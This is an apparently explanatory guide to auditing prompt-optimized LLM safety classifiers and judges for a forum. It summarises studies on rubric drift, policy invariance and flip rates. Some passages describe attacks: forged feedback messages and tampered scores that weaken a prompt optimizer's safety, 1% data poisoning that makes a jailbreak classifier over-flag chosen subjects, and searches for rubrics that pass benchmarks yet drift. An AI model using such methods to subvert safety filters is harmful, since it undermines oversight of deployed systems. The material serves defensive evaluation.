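| Category widened | "threatens or degrades another person" | "threatens or degrades a person or business" | "The new bakery is a disgrace." SAFE becomes VIOLATION |
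| Exception dropped | "Answer SAFE if it criticises, however harshly, what someone said or did in public. If both apply, answer VIOLATION." | Both sentences deleted | "Councillor Reyes's budget is a disgrace." SAFE becomes VIOLATION |
| Threshold word changed | "threatens" | "could be seen as threatening" | "See you at Thursday's meeting, Sam." SAFE becomes VIOLATION |
| Default reversed | "If both apply, answer VIOLATION." | "If both apply, answer SAFE." | "Reyes lied about the budget and won't get home safely tonight." VIOLATION becomes SAFE |
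| Criteria reweighted | No order of importance | "Give most weight to how the person named would feel." | "Reyes voted to close the library and should be ashamed." SAFE becomes VIOLATION |

Four of these edits make the filter stricter. The reversed default lets a threat through as long as some criticism comes with it.

The two deleted sentences, which made an exception for criticism, clarified what "degrades" means. Without them, the classifier may treat a harsh remark about a budget as degrading the councillor behind it. The deletion is still easy to justify because, on a strict reading, the sentences are redundant. The prompt already flags any message that threatens or degrades, even if the message is also criticism, so an optimizer instructed to shorten the prompt could remove them.

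Language models often lose conditions like this when they rewrite a text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when models condensed the working notes of a long-running AI agent, the notes kept an average of only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them in place preserved most of them. The paper suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss, because agents did equally well when software replaced old notes with placeholders. But that comparison counted solved programming tasks, not surviving constraints, so it only weakly supports the explanation.

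*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a similar effect in agents that keep a growing document of lessons. A model that rewrote the whole document at every step eventually reduced it to a much shorter, less informative version, and performance dropped sharply. Some prompt optimizers also rewrite the whole prompt in each round, though neither study involves a safety filter.

One precaution is to divide the prompt into parts. *Promptimizer* (2025), a tool for building personal content filters, gives each filter an overall description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone, so the optimizer can make focused edits. The forum's team could also lock the list of what to leave alone, so that only a person can remove an exception. A new sentence elsewhere in the prompt could still override the exceptions.

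### Labels that follow unwritten rules

An optimizer treats the labels as correct, so it learns whatever the labellers did, including practices that no policy mentions. For example, ERGO learned that the people who labelled the TREC questions had put companies under "human beings".

Suppose the forum's moderators tend to remove any message that names a private person's employer, because those threads usually turn nasty. The written policy doesn't mention employers. After processing a dozen such removals, the optimizer adds the rule "Answer VIOLATION if the message says where a private person works." The filter now blocks a member's message recommending the garage where Sam works. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem if the same moderators had labelled it, because the new rule would also raise the filter's score on that set.

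Somebody with authority over the policy then has to decide whether the moderators' habit is sensible. If it is, it belongs in the written policy, where members can read it and object. If it isn't, the team has to correct the labels before running the optimizer again, or the rule is likely to come back.

Labels can also follow a policy that no longer applies. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that the same content can deserve different labels under different rules, and introduces a moderation dataset of 50,000 notes in which a policy change alters the labels of 10,000. The researchers built the dataset to study such changes, so that one-fifth share is not an estimate for a typical revision. But if a team relaxes a rule and keeps its old labels, the optimizer is rewarded for restoring the old rule. Each label should therefore include its date and the policy version the labeller applied.

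### Behaviour that the validation set leaves open

The validation set constrains the prompt only on the kinds of message it contains, and the forum's may contain none about elections.

A classifier may still classify such messages correctly, because language models often meet requirements that their prompts leave out. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a weather warning, the figure was 22.9%. An exception in a moderation policy is also a conditional requirement, so an operator probably shouldn't rely on the classifier to apply one that the prompt omits.

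The models' performance on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as their performance on stated ones. When the researchers switched to a newer version of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A filter might therefore allow election messages under one prompt and block many of them under the next, even though neither prompt mentions elections.

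The models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt listed many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating every requirement. They followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

Changing the optimizer's score worked better. When COPRO, a standard optimizer in DSPy, used a general grade for following the prompt as its score, it improved the prompts for two tasks but made those for the third, travel advice, slightly worse. When Yang and colleagues instead scored it on each of a task's 20 requirements, including any that the prompt didn't state, accuracy rose on all three tasks, by an average of 5.8 points. The forum's team could give its optimizer a separate score for each exception in the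 written policy, which would require some labelled election messages.

### Judges that drift while the benchmark holds steady

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a rewrite can pass its tests and still change verdicts on other inputs. The paper covers language models that act as judges, which read a question, two answers and a rubric, then pick the better answer. Agreement is the share of picks that match the preferences recorded in the dataset, so random guessing would score about 50%. A safety classifier judges one text instead of comparing two, but both take their criteria from text that people or software can edit.

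Each setting pairs a benchmark, on which the team checks a new rubric, with a target domain, where the judge will work without such a check. In the researchers' definition, a new rubric causes drift if it meets two conditions:

- agreement on the target falls by more than a margin τ
- agreement on the benchmark falls by no more than a small tolerance ε

Two of their methods did not set out to cause drift. In one, a language model rewrote the rubric under general guidelines, with no information about the judge's performance. The other optimized the rubric for the benchmark alone. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, rewriting without feedback lowered agreement on the target in all four settings, while agreement on the benchmark rose slightly. These are the figures in percent, with the original rubric first:

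| Criterion | Benchmark | Target | Agreement on benchmark | Agreement on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | Real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 72.8 → 73.4 | 61.9 → 57.2 |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | Creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8 → 73.4 | 59.1 → 56.2 |
| Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6 → 69.7 | 82.6 → 80.2 |
| Harmlessness | Anthropic's hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 → 67.6 | 69.8 → 67.7 |

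Optimizing for the benchmark alone lowered agreement on the target in three settings and raised it in one.

These results show that drift can happen, but they probably overstate how often it does. One model rewrote the rubrics without feedback on the judge's performance, but the researchers used that performance to choose which rubric to report. From up to 30 candidates per setting, they took those that kept up agreement on the benchmark and reported the one with the lowest agreement on the target, so the table shows something close to the worst of these rewrites. Ding and colleagues write that they chose the final rubric this way for every method, which would include optimizing for the benchmark alone, although that search itself used no target data. An operator wouldn't pick the worst candidate on purpose, but couldn't identify it without data from the target domain.

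Most of the drops are also small. With 1,000 test items per domain, a two-point difference could easily be noise, and only the 4.7-point drop on real-world questions is clearly larger than that. In the helpfulness settings, the benchmark's preferences come from GPT-4 ratings and the target's come from people, so some of the lost agreement may reflect that difference rather than a worse rubric. The effect also depends on the judge. When Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 used the same four rubrics, agreement on the target fell in five of the eight cases and rose in three.

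When the researchers searched for rubrics that passed the benchmark but failed on the target, agreement with Qwen3-14B fell by up to 9.5 points on helpfulness and 27.9 points on harmlessness.

### Drifted rubrics that look like improvements

One of the rubrics written without feedback shows how easily a change in criteria can go unnoticed. The original rubric lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and includes a warning that the judge should not be swayed by the length or order of the answers. The rewrite lists accuracy and completeness, clarity, depth, and safety. It reads well and each item is reasonable, but it drops creativity and the warnings about length and order, and it makes safety part of helpfulness.

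Such omissions matter because a judge given a list of criteria is free to ignore anything not on it, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics. The survey also cites a study in which rubrics written by models focused on surface features, such as format and length, and neglected implicit limits, such as safety boundaries. Replacing them with rubrics written by human annotators improved the accuracy of judgements by an average of 27%.

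Reweighting caused some of the changed verdicts under the rubrics from Ding and colleagues' deliberate search. One question asked how a startup founder at a party might mention their line of work. The original rubric favoured an answer with several phrasings, matching the recorded preference, while the new one penalized unrequested context and favoured a single direct reply. For another question, "Do you cheat when playing games?", the recorded preference was for an answer that explained why cheating is unfair. Under the new harmlessness rubric, the judge chose a bare denial because it engaged less with the subject. A safety filter with the same idea in its prompt might start blocking harmless conversations merely because they discuss a sensitive subject.

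Ding and colleagues also tested whether a reader would notice. They showed a separate language model the original and new rubrics without saying which was which, and asked which was better designed, 30 times for each pair. The model always preferred the new rubrics from the deliberate search and the two helpfulness rubrics written without feedback. It preferred the two harmlessness rubrics written without feedback in 43% and 87% of comparisons. No people took part, and thirty runs of one model are much less informative than 30 independent readers. Still, an operator should not treat a language model's preference for a rewritten prompt as evidence that the scope is unchanged.

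Adding more judges helped very little. A majority vote of three models, all using the drifted rubric from the deliberate search, recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points of agreement on the target. The models tended to make the same mistakes because they all used the same rubric.

A second benchmark helped in some cases. When Ding and colleagues accepted only rubrics that held up on two benchmarks, the drop on real-world questions shrank from 9.5 points to 4.3. On RMB, the drop stayed at 27.9 points, even though the chosen rubric scored higher than the original on both selection benchmarks. Another benchmark can reveal a scope change only if it covers the content that is now treated differently.

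Models trained on a drifted rubric's preferences can also retain the drift after the rubric is corrected. The researchers trained some chatbots on preferences from a drifted rubric and others on preferences from the original. On the target domains, an outside judge preferred the answers of the chatbots trained under the drifted rubric in only about 40% of comparisons. An operator who trains a small, fast classifier on the verdicts of a prompt-based one could have the same problem. After correcting the prompt, the operator would still need to retrain the small classifier on new labels.

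### Wrong or tampered feedback

Unwritten conventions are at least consistent, but feedback can also be wrong because a moderator was in a hurry or someone wanted the optimizer to learn the wrong thing. If the forum counts members' reports as labels and 30 supporters of Councillor Reyes report every post that criticizes Reyes, the optimizer may learn to treat such criticism as a violation. This can happen even if the supporters don't know the optimizer exists.

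Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied deliberate tampering with optimizers that rewrite a chatbot's system prompt. They did not test safety filters. They compared the share of harmful requests that succeeded before optimization with the share at the worst point of a 50-step run. When the score rewarded helpfulness, filling the optimizer's data with harmful requests lowered the share slightly, from 7% to 5%. Tampering with the score raised the share by as much as 48 percentage points.

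An attacker could raise the share without access to the real score by writing messages that imitated feedback. These messages raised it by 23 points when all the optimizer's data was harmful requests, and by 10 points when only a tenth was. The defence that helped was to mark where each user's message began and ended, so that the optimizer could tell it apart from real feedback. This cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score.

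This precaution is particularly important for a safety classifier, because its optimizer reads messages from people the filter has blocked. It doesn't help with false reports or bad labels, because those arrive through the proper channel. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating when they disagree, but did not test this.

They also found that a score chosen in good faith can weaken safety. When they replaced the helpfulness score with a correctness score, the same harmful requests raised the success rate by 18 points without any tampering. The helpfulness score had apparently rewarded safe behaviour as a side effect, and the correctness score did so less. An operator who changes the optimizer's score should therefore check the scope again, even if the labels have not changed.

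Tampering can also target a single subject. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training data of a classifier that its operator retrains on newly discovered jailbreaks. With 1% of the data corrupted, the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the targeted subjects. On professional law, one of those subjects, it flagged 98%. The average on other subjects was 4.7%, and a classifier trained on clean data flagged almost no harmless questions. The overall false positive rate would have risen, but it would not have shown that the classifier was flagging almost every harmless question on one subject.

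### A block-rate table by topic

To find such changes, an auditor can count how often each version blocks messages on each topic. Suppose the forum's optimizer produces a new prompt, and the team tests it on the same 1,000 labelled messages as the original. Every overall measure improves:

| Measure | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| TPR | 90% | 95% |
| FPR | 5.0% | 4.3% |

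A team that looked only at these figures would release the new prompt. Here are the same verdicts by topic:

| Topic | Messages | Blocked by original | Blocked by new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | | | |
| Elections and council votes | 50 | 4 (8%) | 12 (24%) |
| Disputes between neighbours | 200 | 14 (7%) | 8 (4%) |
| Sport | 150 | 12 (8%) | 6 (4%) |
| Buying and selling | 250 | 5 (2%) | 4 (1.6%) |
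| Everything else | 150 | 5 (3.3%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| **Violating** | | | |
| Direct threats | 70 | 68 (97%) | 69 (99%) |
| Veiled threats | 50 | 34 (68%) | 49 (98%) |
| Degrading insults | 80 | 78 (98%) | 72 (90%) |

The new prompt wrongly blocks three times as many election messages as the original. The overall FPR still falls because the prompt improves on every other permitted topic and elections make up only a sixteenth of the permitted messages. The table also shows that the new prompt misses more degrading insults. This loss isn't visible in the overall TPR because the prompt catches many more veiled threats.

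The new prompt had the lower FPR on the test set, but a different mix of topics on the live forum can reverse that result. In the month before an election, messages about it might make up 30% of permitted traffic. At the rates in the table, the original prompt would then have an FPR of 5.8% and the new one 9.3%.

The rows have to be narrow enough to show changes in individual topics. If the team had put elections and disputes between neighbours in a single row called "local affairs", the number of blocked messages would have gone from 18 to 20 out of 250, and nobody would have investigated. The system in *DriftGuard* (2026), which concerns toxicity classifiers that operators retrain, separately monitors areas such as coded language and abuse of one group, because these can increase while live traffic as a whole changes only modestly.

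The table can start with one row for each category the policy forbids and one for each exception, then add rows for languages and for groups the filter might treat unfairly. The team should fix the list before it sees any results, because someone who chooses the rows afterwards can usually find a grouping in which nothing seems to have changed. A table with 40 rows will also contain some large changes by chance, so before acting on the jump from 4 to 12, an auditor should test both prompts on a few hundred new election messages.

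The team can do much of this work without labels. It can run both prompts on the same 100,000 recent messages, sort the messages by topic with a separate model, and compare the share of each topic that each prompt blocks. Only about one message in a thousand on the forum is violating, so if a prompt blocks 8% of election messages, nearly all of those blocks are mistakes, and a rise to 24% would be a clear warning. Using the same messages for both prompts also makes the team less likely to mistake a sudden wave of real threats for a change in the prompt.

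People then have to read a sample of the messages that only the new prompt blocks. Some will be violations that the original missed, and the policy team may decide that others should count as violations from now on. The sample should include messages from the "everything else" row, since a scope change may affect a subject that nobody listed.

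## Testing whether verdicts follow the policy or its wording

A block-rate table can show that the forum's new prompt blocks more election messages, but not why. The prompt may contain a rule that covers those messages, which the policy team can approve or delete. Or the rules may mean the same as before, and the classifier may be reacting to the new phrasing. To find out which, an auditor has to change the wording and the meaning separately and run the same messages through each version of the prompt.

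Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, set out a test with three requirements:

- If a policy is reworded without a change of meaning, verdicts should stay the same.
- If it becomes more lenient, verdicts should move from unsafe to safe and almost never the other way.
- Any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

They call this property policy invariance. The judges in their study are language models that read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then label the record SAFE or UNSAFE. Researchers use these labels to score agents after the fact, whereas a safety classifier has to act at once, but the judges and the classifier both apply written rules to a text. None of the policy rewrites they tested came from a prompt optimizer.

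### Flips and jitter

Language models sometimes give different answers to identical inputs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make their output repeatable. Jitter is the rate at which verdicts differ when the identical prompt and input are run again. Weng and colleagues subtract it from the rate at which verdicts change after a rewrite:

excess flip rate = flip rate − jitter

If a reworded prompt changes the verdict on 40 of the forum's 500 test messages, the flip rate is 8%. If two runs of the unchanged prompt disagree on 30 of the 500 messages, jitter is 6%, and the rewording accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the flip rate.

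To measure jitter, the researchers ran each prompt three times and counted how many of the three pairs of runs disagreed. A record labelled SAFE, SAFE and UNSAFE has two disagreeing pairs out of three. Correcting for jitter reduces the share of verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites from about 7.9% to 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 8.7% to 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The drop is larger for GPT-5.4-mini because its verdicts vary far more between runs of the same prompt.

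Subtracting the rate at which two runs of the old prompt disagree can also hide a real change. Suppose the old prompt flags a message half the time and the new prompt always flags it. Two runs of the old prompt disagree half the time, and so do a run of the old prompt and a run of the new one. Subtracting one rate from the other gives zero, even though the new prompt flags the message twice as often. An auditor should therefore also compare how often each prompt flags the messages whose verdicts vary between runs.

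### Certifying that two texts mean the same

The first requirement only makes sense if the rewrite is equivalent to the original. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions. This table shows example edits to the forum's prompt that would fail this comparison.

| Dimension | What has to stay the same | An edit that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic force | The strength of "must", "should" or "may" | "Answer VIOLATION" becomes "Consider answering VIOLATION" |
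| Scope | The behaviour covered | "Threatens" becomes "threatens or wishes harm on" |
| Exceptions | The exceptions and what triggers them | Only criticism of elected officials remains protected |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the behaviour | "Unless the writer shows that it was a joke" |
| Default rule | The verdict in unclear cases | "If in doubt, answer VIOLATION" |
| Implied threshold | How serious the behaviour has to be | "Degrades" becomes "seriously degrades" |

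The three annotators rated each of the six dimensions as preserved, weakened or broken. A rewrite counted as certified-equivalent only if all three annotators rated every dimension as preserved. Of the rewrites intended to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time, and a language model rewrote the others until they passed.

Some of these rewrites changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive voice. Others replaced phrases, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. For comparison, the researchers also wrote versions meant to change the policy slightly, for example by softening "must not" to "should avoid".

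### How the judges did

The original policy had six rules, including ones on fraud, illegal activity and sharing user data. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 agent records under it, and the other models judged 200 to 300. The last row shows results for a larger model, added to see whether scale solves the problem.

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, worst type of rewrite | Flips from strict to lenient policy | Policy Invariance Score |
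|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 35.0% | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 0.54 |

The study's headline result is that equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above jitter. That figure is for DeepSeek on a policy with its exceptions moved to the front. Gemini's figure for rearranged sentences is higher, at 10.4%.

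In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted public-health material on a blog. DeepSeek classified this as safe in all three runs, and again when the policy was in the passive voice. It switched to unsafe when synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, and also when the exceptions were moved to the front. Human labelers had marked the case safe. In another case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. A judge classified the refusal as unsafe until the exceptions were moved, then correctly classified it as safe. A flip rate measures only instability, so an auditor also needs labels to know which verdict was correct.

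The test of the second requirement used a strict policy and a lenient one, both covering the same six subjects. The strict policy included phrases like "no exceptions" and an instruction to answer UNSAFE when in doubt. The lenient one included phrases like "clearly and significantly" and an instruction to lean toward SAFE. Across the five judges, 516 verdicts changed under the lenient policy, 515 of them from unsafe to safe.

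The judges may have overreacted, though. Human labellers had labelled each record in this test twice, once under a strict protocol and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agreed. The four smaller judges still changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear records. This suggests that a general instruction to be lenient can override the details of a case, but it doesn't prove an error, because the labellers' protocols and the judges' policies were different texts.

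In the paper's results, switching to a lenient policy changed about nine times as many of Claude Haiku's verdicts as rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. For large changes, then, the results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The conclusion holds better for small changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flips of 4.9% for Claude Haiku and 6.1% for Gemini, close to what equivalent rewrites produced. Optimizers often make edits of about that size.

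### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine the three requirements into one number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U), or 0 if the result is negative

E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips that occur on clear records under equivalent rewrites. The paper calls these flips unreasonable, and U ranged from 18% to 43% among the four smaller judges.

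GPT-5.4-mini had E = 0.011, D = 0.992 and U = 0.18. The sum in brackets is 0.0044 + 0.0024 + 0.054 = 0.0608. Five times that is 0.304, which leaves a score of 0.70.

Almost nine-tenths of the deduction comes from U, the weakest of the three measures. U counts raw flips without correcting for jitter, and a judge that rarely flips can still have a high share of unreasonable flips. For example, rewrites changed GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts no more often than identical reruns did, and all its strict-to-lenient flips went in the right direction, yet it scored only 0.54 because 31% of its flips were unreasonable. If flips were spread randomly across the five types of rewrite (three of them equivalent) and the 150 records used for this measure (100 of them clear), 40% would count as unreasonable. So the 31% isn't evidence that this model reacts to wording. It may only reflect the model's jitter, though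 jitter is still a fault in a filter.

The excess flip rate on clear records alone is more useful to an auditor. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically distinguishable from zero.

Gemini's low score of 0.03 comes from counting every reply that software couldn't read as a flip, which raises E from 7.6% to 26.6%. Leaving those replies out gives a score of 0.41. Unreadable replies do matter to the operator of a live filter, but fixing them is a different task from fixing sensitivity to wording. The score also doesn't measure how many verdicts change when a policy becomes more lenient, so a judge that changed only one verdict out of 200, in the right direction, would have a perfect D.

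An operator also cannot rely on a score from someone else's test. Under a second policy with different rules, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1% and Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. When the researchers later repeated the original test, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, possibly because the provider had updated the model. They therefore propose a Judge Card, a form that records the score and its components along with the model version, audit date, policy, test items, settings, jitter and unreadable replies.

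In another experiment, adding a version number and a note about a review to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, before any correction for jitter. A team should therefore keep its change log out of the classifier prompt.

### Other tests of rewording

Flip rates count changes in both directions, whereas the share of items flagged rises if a rewording makes a classifier stricter overall. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured this share with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 12 prompts that all defined harm the same way. The judge labelled six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, a difference of 24.2 points.

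Some prompts asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and others for an overall judgement, and half gave the judge an expert persona, but most of the variation in rates came from surface wording. Among three prompts with the same structure and no persona, one began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and led to a rate of 17.8%. Another began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level" and led to 35.1%. The largest difference between prompts that differed only in wording was 20.1 points.

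Nobody certified these prompts as equivalent, and Zhang did not measure jitter. Jitter is unlikely to explain a shift of 20 points, because random flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The third wording in each group also gave DeepSeek V3 the highest rate all four times. But Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate. The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, a quarter of the total, where the harmful share moved by up to 39.6 points. The share didn't move on harassment, but only because the judge found no harmful responses under any prompt, so that result gives the forum little reassurance.

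Rewording a rubric also affects judges that give scores instead of verdicts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system that scores essays, summaries and other texts, a task quite different from safety classification. RULERS converts a rubric into a fixed checklist once. The judge then applies it to every text and quotes evidence for its scores, and a final step adjusts the scores to match human ones. The researchers tested each rubric in its original form, in reverse order and in a paraphrase. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable for RULERS and tended to shift more for methods that read the rubric directly.

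When Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist, agreement fell on all four datasets, from 0.71 to 0.68 on one set of essays and from 0.61 to 0.55 on short texts generated from data (1 is perfect agreement). Several of these differences are within the margin of error. A fixed checklist also preserves any mistake made in converting the rubric, so they warn that it can't repair a vague one. An operator who freezes a classifier's rules this way still has to compare the checklist with the written policy.

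Verdicts can depend even on how a rubric's levels are numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, converting the scores back never gave better agreement than running the original rubric again, and often gave worse. A classifier prompt that rates severity from 1 to 5 could have the same weakness.

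### Does the classifier apply the rules at all?

A classifier that ignores its prompt would pass every rewording test. The strict and lenient pair is meant to catch this, but a classifier could also pass that test by following a general instruction to lean toward SAFE while making little use of the individual rules. An auditor can change a single rule to test more directly whether the classifier uses it.

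Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion in rubrics for health advice, so that answers that had passed should now fail. The judge, a small Qwen model from 2024, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A separate model wrote the reversed criteria, and although they were checked by hand, flaws in them may explain some of the failures. The judge still did far worse than those in the strict-to-lenient test, where changes were almost always in the expected direction, although the judges and tasks differ.

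In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar test on actual safety classifiers. They took texts that violated a policy and deleted only the rule that each one broke, so the correct verdict became safe. Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%. Shuffling the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The researchers were promoting a competing classifier, and they don't report jitter, but any operator can easily repeat the rule-deletion test.

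The deletion test can give different results for different rules. If the forum deletes its rule against threats, the classifier may still flag them, because almost any language model has learned that threats are bad. If the forum deletes an obscure rule about advertising, the classifier has no similar learned tendency to keep flagging violations. Cases are difficult when the policy conflicts with what the model has already learned.

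In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of the same name on such cases. Its training data pair the same content with contradictory policies, from very permissive to very strict, and label each pair as its policy requires. No single view of what counts as hate speech could therefore give the right label under all of them. The researchers started with one moderate policy for each of seven subjects and wrote four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also wrote versions that left out a definition or a protected group.

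One way to test whether a classifier follows its policy is to give it two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same message. Suppose a forum writes two trial policies, one forbidding all threats and one forbidding only threats of bodily harm. "I'm going to damage your car, Sam" is a violation under the first and permitted under the second. A classifier that ignores the policy text will give the same verdict both times, so it will be right exactly once. On a set of such messages, its accuracy will be 50%, but it won't get both verdicts right for any message. The share of messages with both verdicts right therefore measures how far the classifier follows the text.

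CoPE was tested on policies and content left out of its training. It reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. Its weakest subject was harassment, where it scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. The test policies came from the same families as the training policies, so they were probably easier than a new operator's rules would be. The scores also combine content on which the policies disagree with content that every policy treats alike.

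A classifier may fail this test because its maker trained it never to approve certain content. An operator might accept that for slurs or threats of violence. But an exception added to the prompt may then have no effect, and the policy team should know this before promising the exception to members.

For finer tests, the forum could borrow from *AdaGuard* (2026), which builds training and test data by changing a permission, condition, threshold or exception in a policy while the agent's behaviour stays the same. It also builds a set that varies the behaviour under a fixed policy. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise changes the text under review and keeps the rubric fixed, so its results can show that a judge recognizes a reworded violation, but not that its verdicts would change when the rules do.

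### Applying the test to an optimized prompt

Weng and colleagues tried to write equivalent rewrites. An optimizer tries to raise a score, so its prompt will usually differ in meaning from the written policy, and some of its changed verdicts will be the improvements that the team wanted. The auditor's task is to explain each change:

1. Three policy specialists compare the optimized prompt with the written policy on the six dimensions and list every difference. They do this before they see any verdicts.
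2. The team runs the same messages with both texts, adding only the same instruction about the form of the answer to each. It repeats each run to measure jitter.
3. The specialists look at every message whose verdict changed and ask whether a listed difference accounts for it.
4. Changes that nobody can explain count against the prompt.

Suppose the forum does this with 500 messages, and 45 verdicts change:

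| Finding | Messages | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict doesn't hold on further runs | 9 | Count as jitter |
| A veiled threat that the written policy already forbids | 16 | Accept as a correction |
| The specialists disagree about the right verdict | 5 | Refer to the policy team |
| A remark about an election, caught by the sentence about wishing for something bad | 12 | Remove the sentence or change the written policy |
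| Neither text explains the change | 3 | Count against the prompt |

The 12 election messages come from a difference in scope that the specialists should have found in step 1, and the policy team can discuss it without statistics. The three unexplained changes are harder to deal with. They make up only 0.6% of the test, but if the test messages were a random sample of live traffic, that rate would mean about 6,000 changes per million messages.

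If the specialists find no differences, the prompt is certified-equivalent and the team can report the excess flip rate directly. The team should compare single runs with single runs, because mixing these with comparisons between a single run and a majority of runs would make the excess look too low. For example, if a classifier flags a message one time in ten, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with the majority of three runs only 12% of the time. Weng and colleagues calculate that when jitter is 5%, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 185 items and detecting 3 points takes about 480.

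The team can also reword the optimized prompt. An optimizer tries many phrasings, so the winning prompt may score well partly because of incidental wording, much as trivia about honey and dolphins disrupted GPT-5 Mini. A person who understands the rules can write two or three equivalent versions, have them certified, and score them on fresh messages. If the gain over the old prompt disappears, the new rules probably did not produce it.

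### Cost and disputed meanings

The obvious objection is the amount of annotation required. With three annotators rating six dimensions, the study's 500 pairs required 9,000 ratings in the first round, for a policy of only six rules. The work grows in proportion to the policy's length, and Weng and colleagues say they can't yet make claims about policies with hundreds of clauses. Their software can check a rewrite's length and look for the verdict words, but it can't certify that the rewrite is equivalent to the original. Having a language model certify equivalence would be risky, since Ding and colleagues found that one often preferred rubrics that had drifted.

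An operator has far less work to do than the researchers did, because it certifies one prompt instead of hundreds of rewrites. For a prompt with 40 rules, three specialists would give 720 ratings, which would take about six hours in total at half a minute each. That is practical for a monthly release but probably not for a daily one. Checking only the edited rules would save time but could miss an old exception that a new sentence overrides.

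Chakrabarti and colleagues prepared CoPE's training data with a less laborious procedure. A language model reworded each policy, an automated labeller applied both versions to the same content, and people reviewed only the items with different labels. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. An auditor using this procedure would miss any difference in meaning that no test item covers. An F1 of 0.9 is also a loose standard. If each version flags 200 messages and both flag 180 of the same ones, the F1 is 0.9 but the versions disagree on 40 messages.

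The second objection is that people disagree about what counts as equivalent, and Weng and colleagues' own examples are debatable. One certified type of rewrite changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent". But a home address in a public directory may be private without being confidential, and an employer can authorize a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. A judge that changes its verdict after such a rewrite may be responding to a difference in meaning that the annotators missed.

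Moving an exception to the front is also contentious, because it can turn a prohibition into something closer to a permission. Weng and colleagues reply that the order of clauses in their policies implies no priority. When they repeated one analysis without these rewrites, 15% to 34% of the remaining flips were unreasonable, compared with 18% to 43% in the original analysis.

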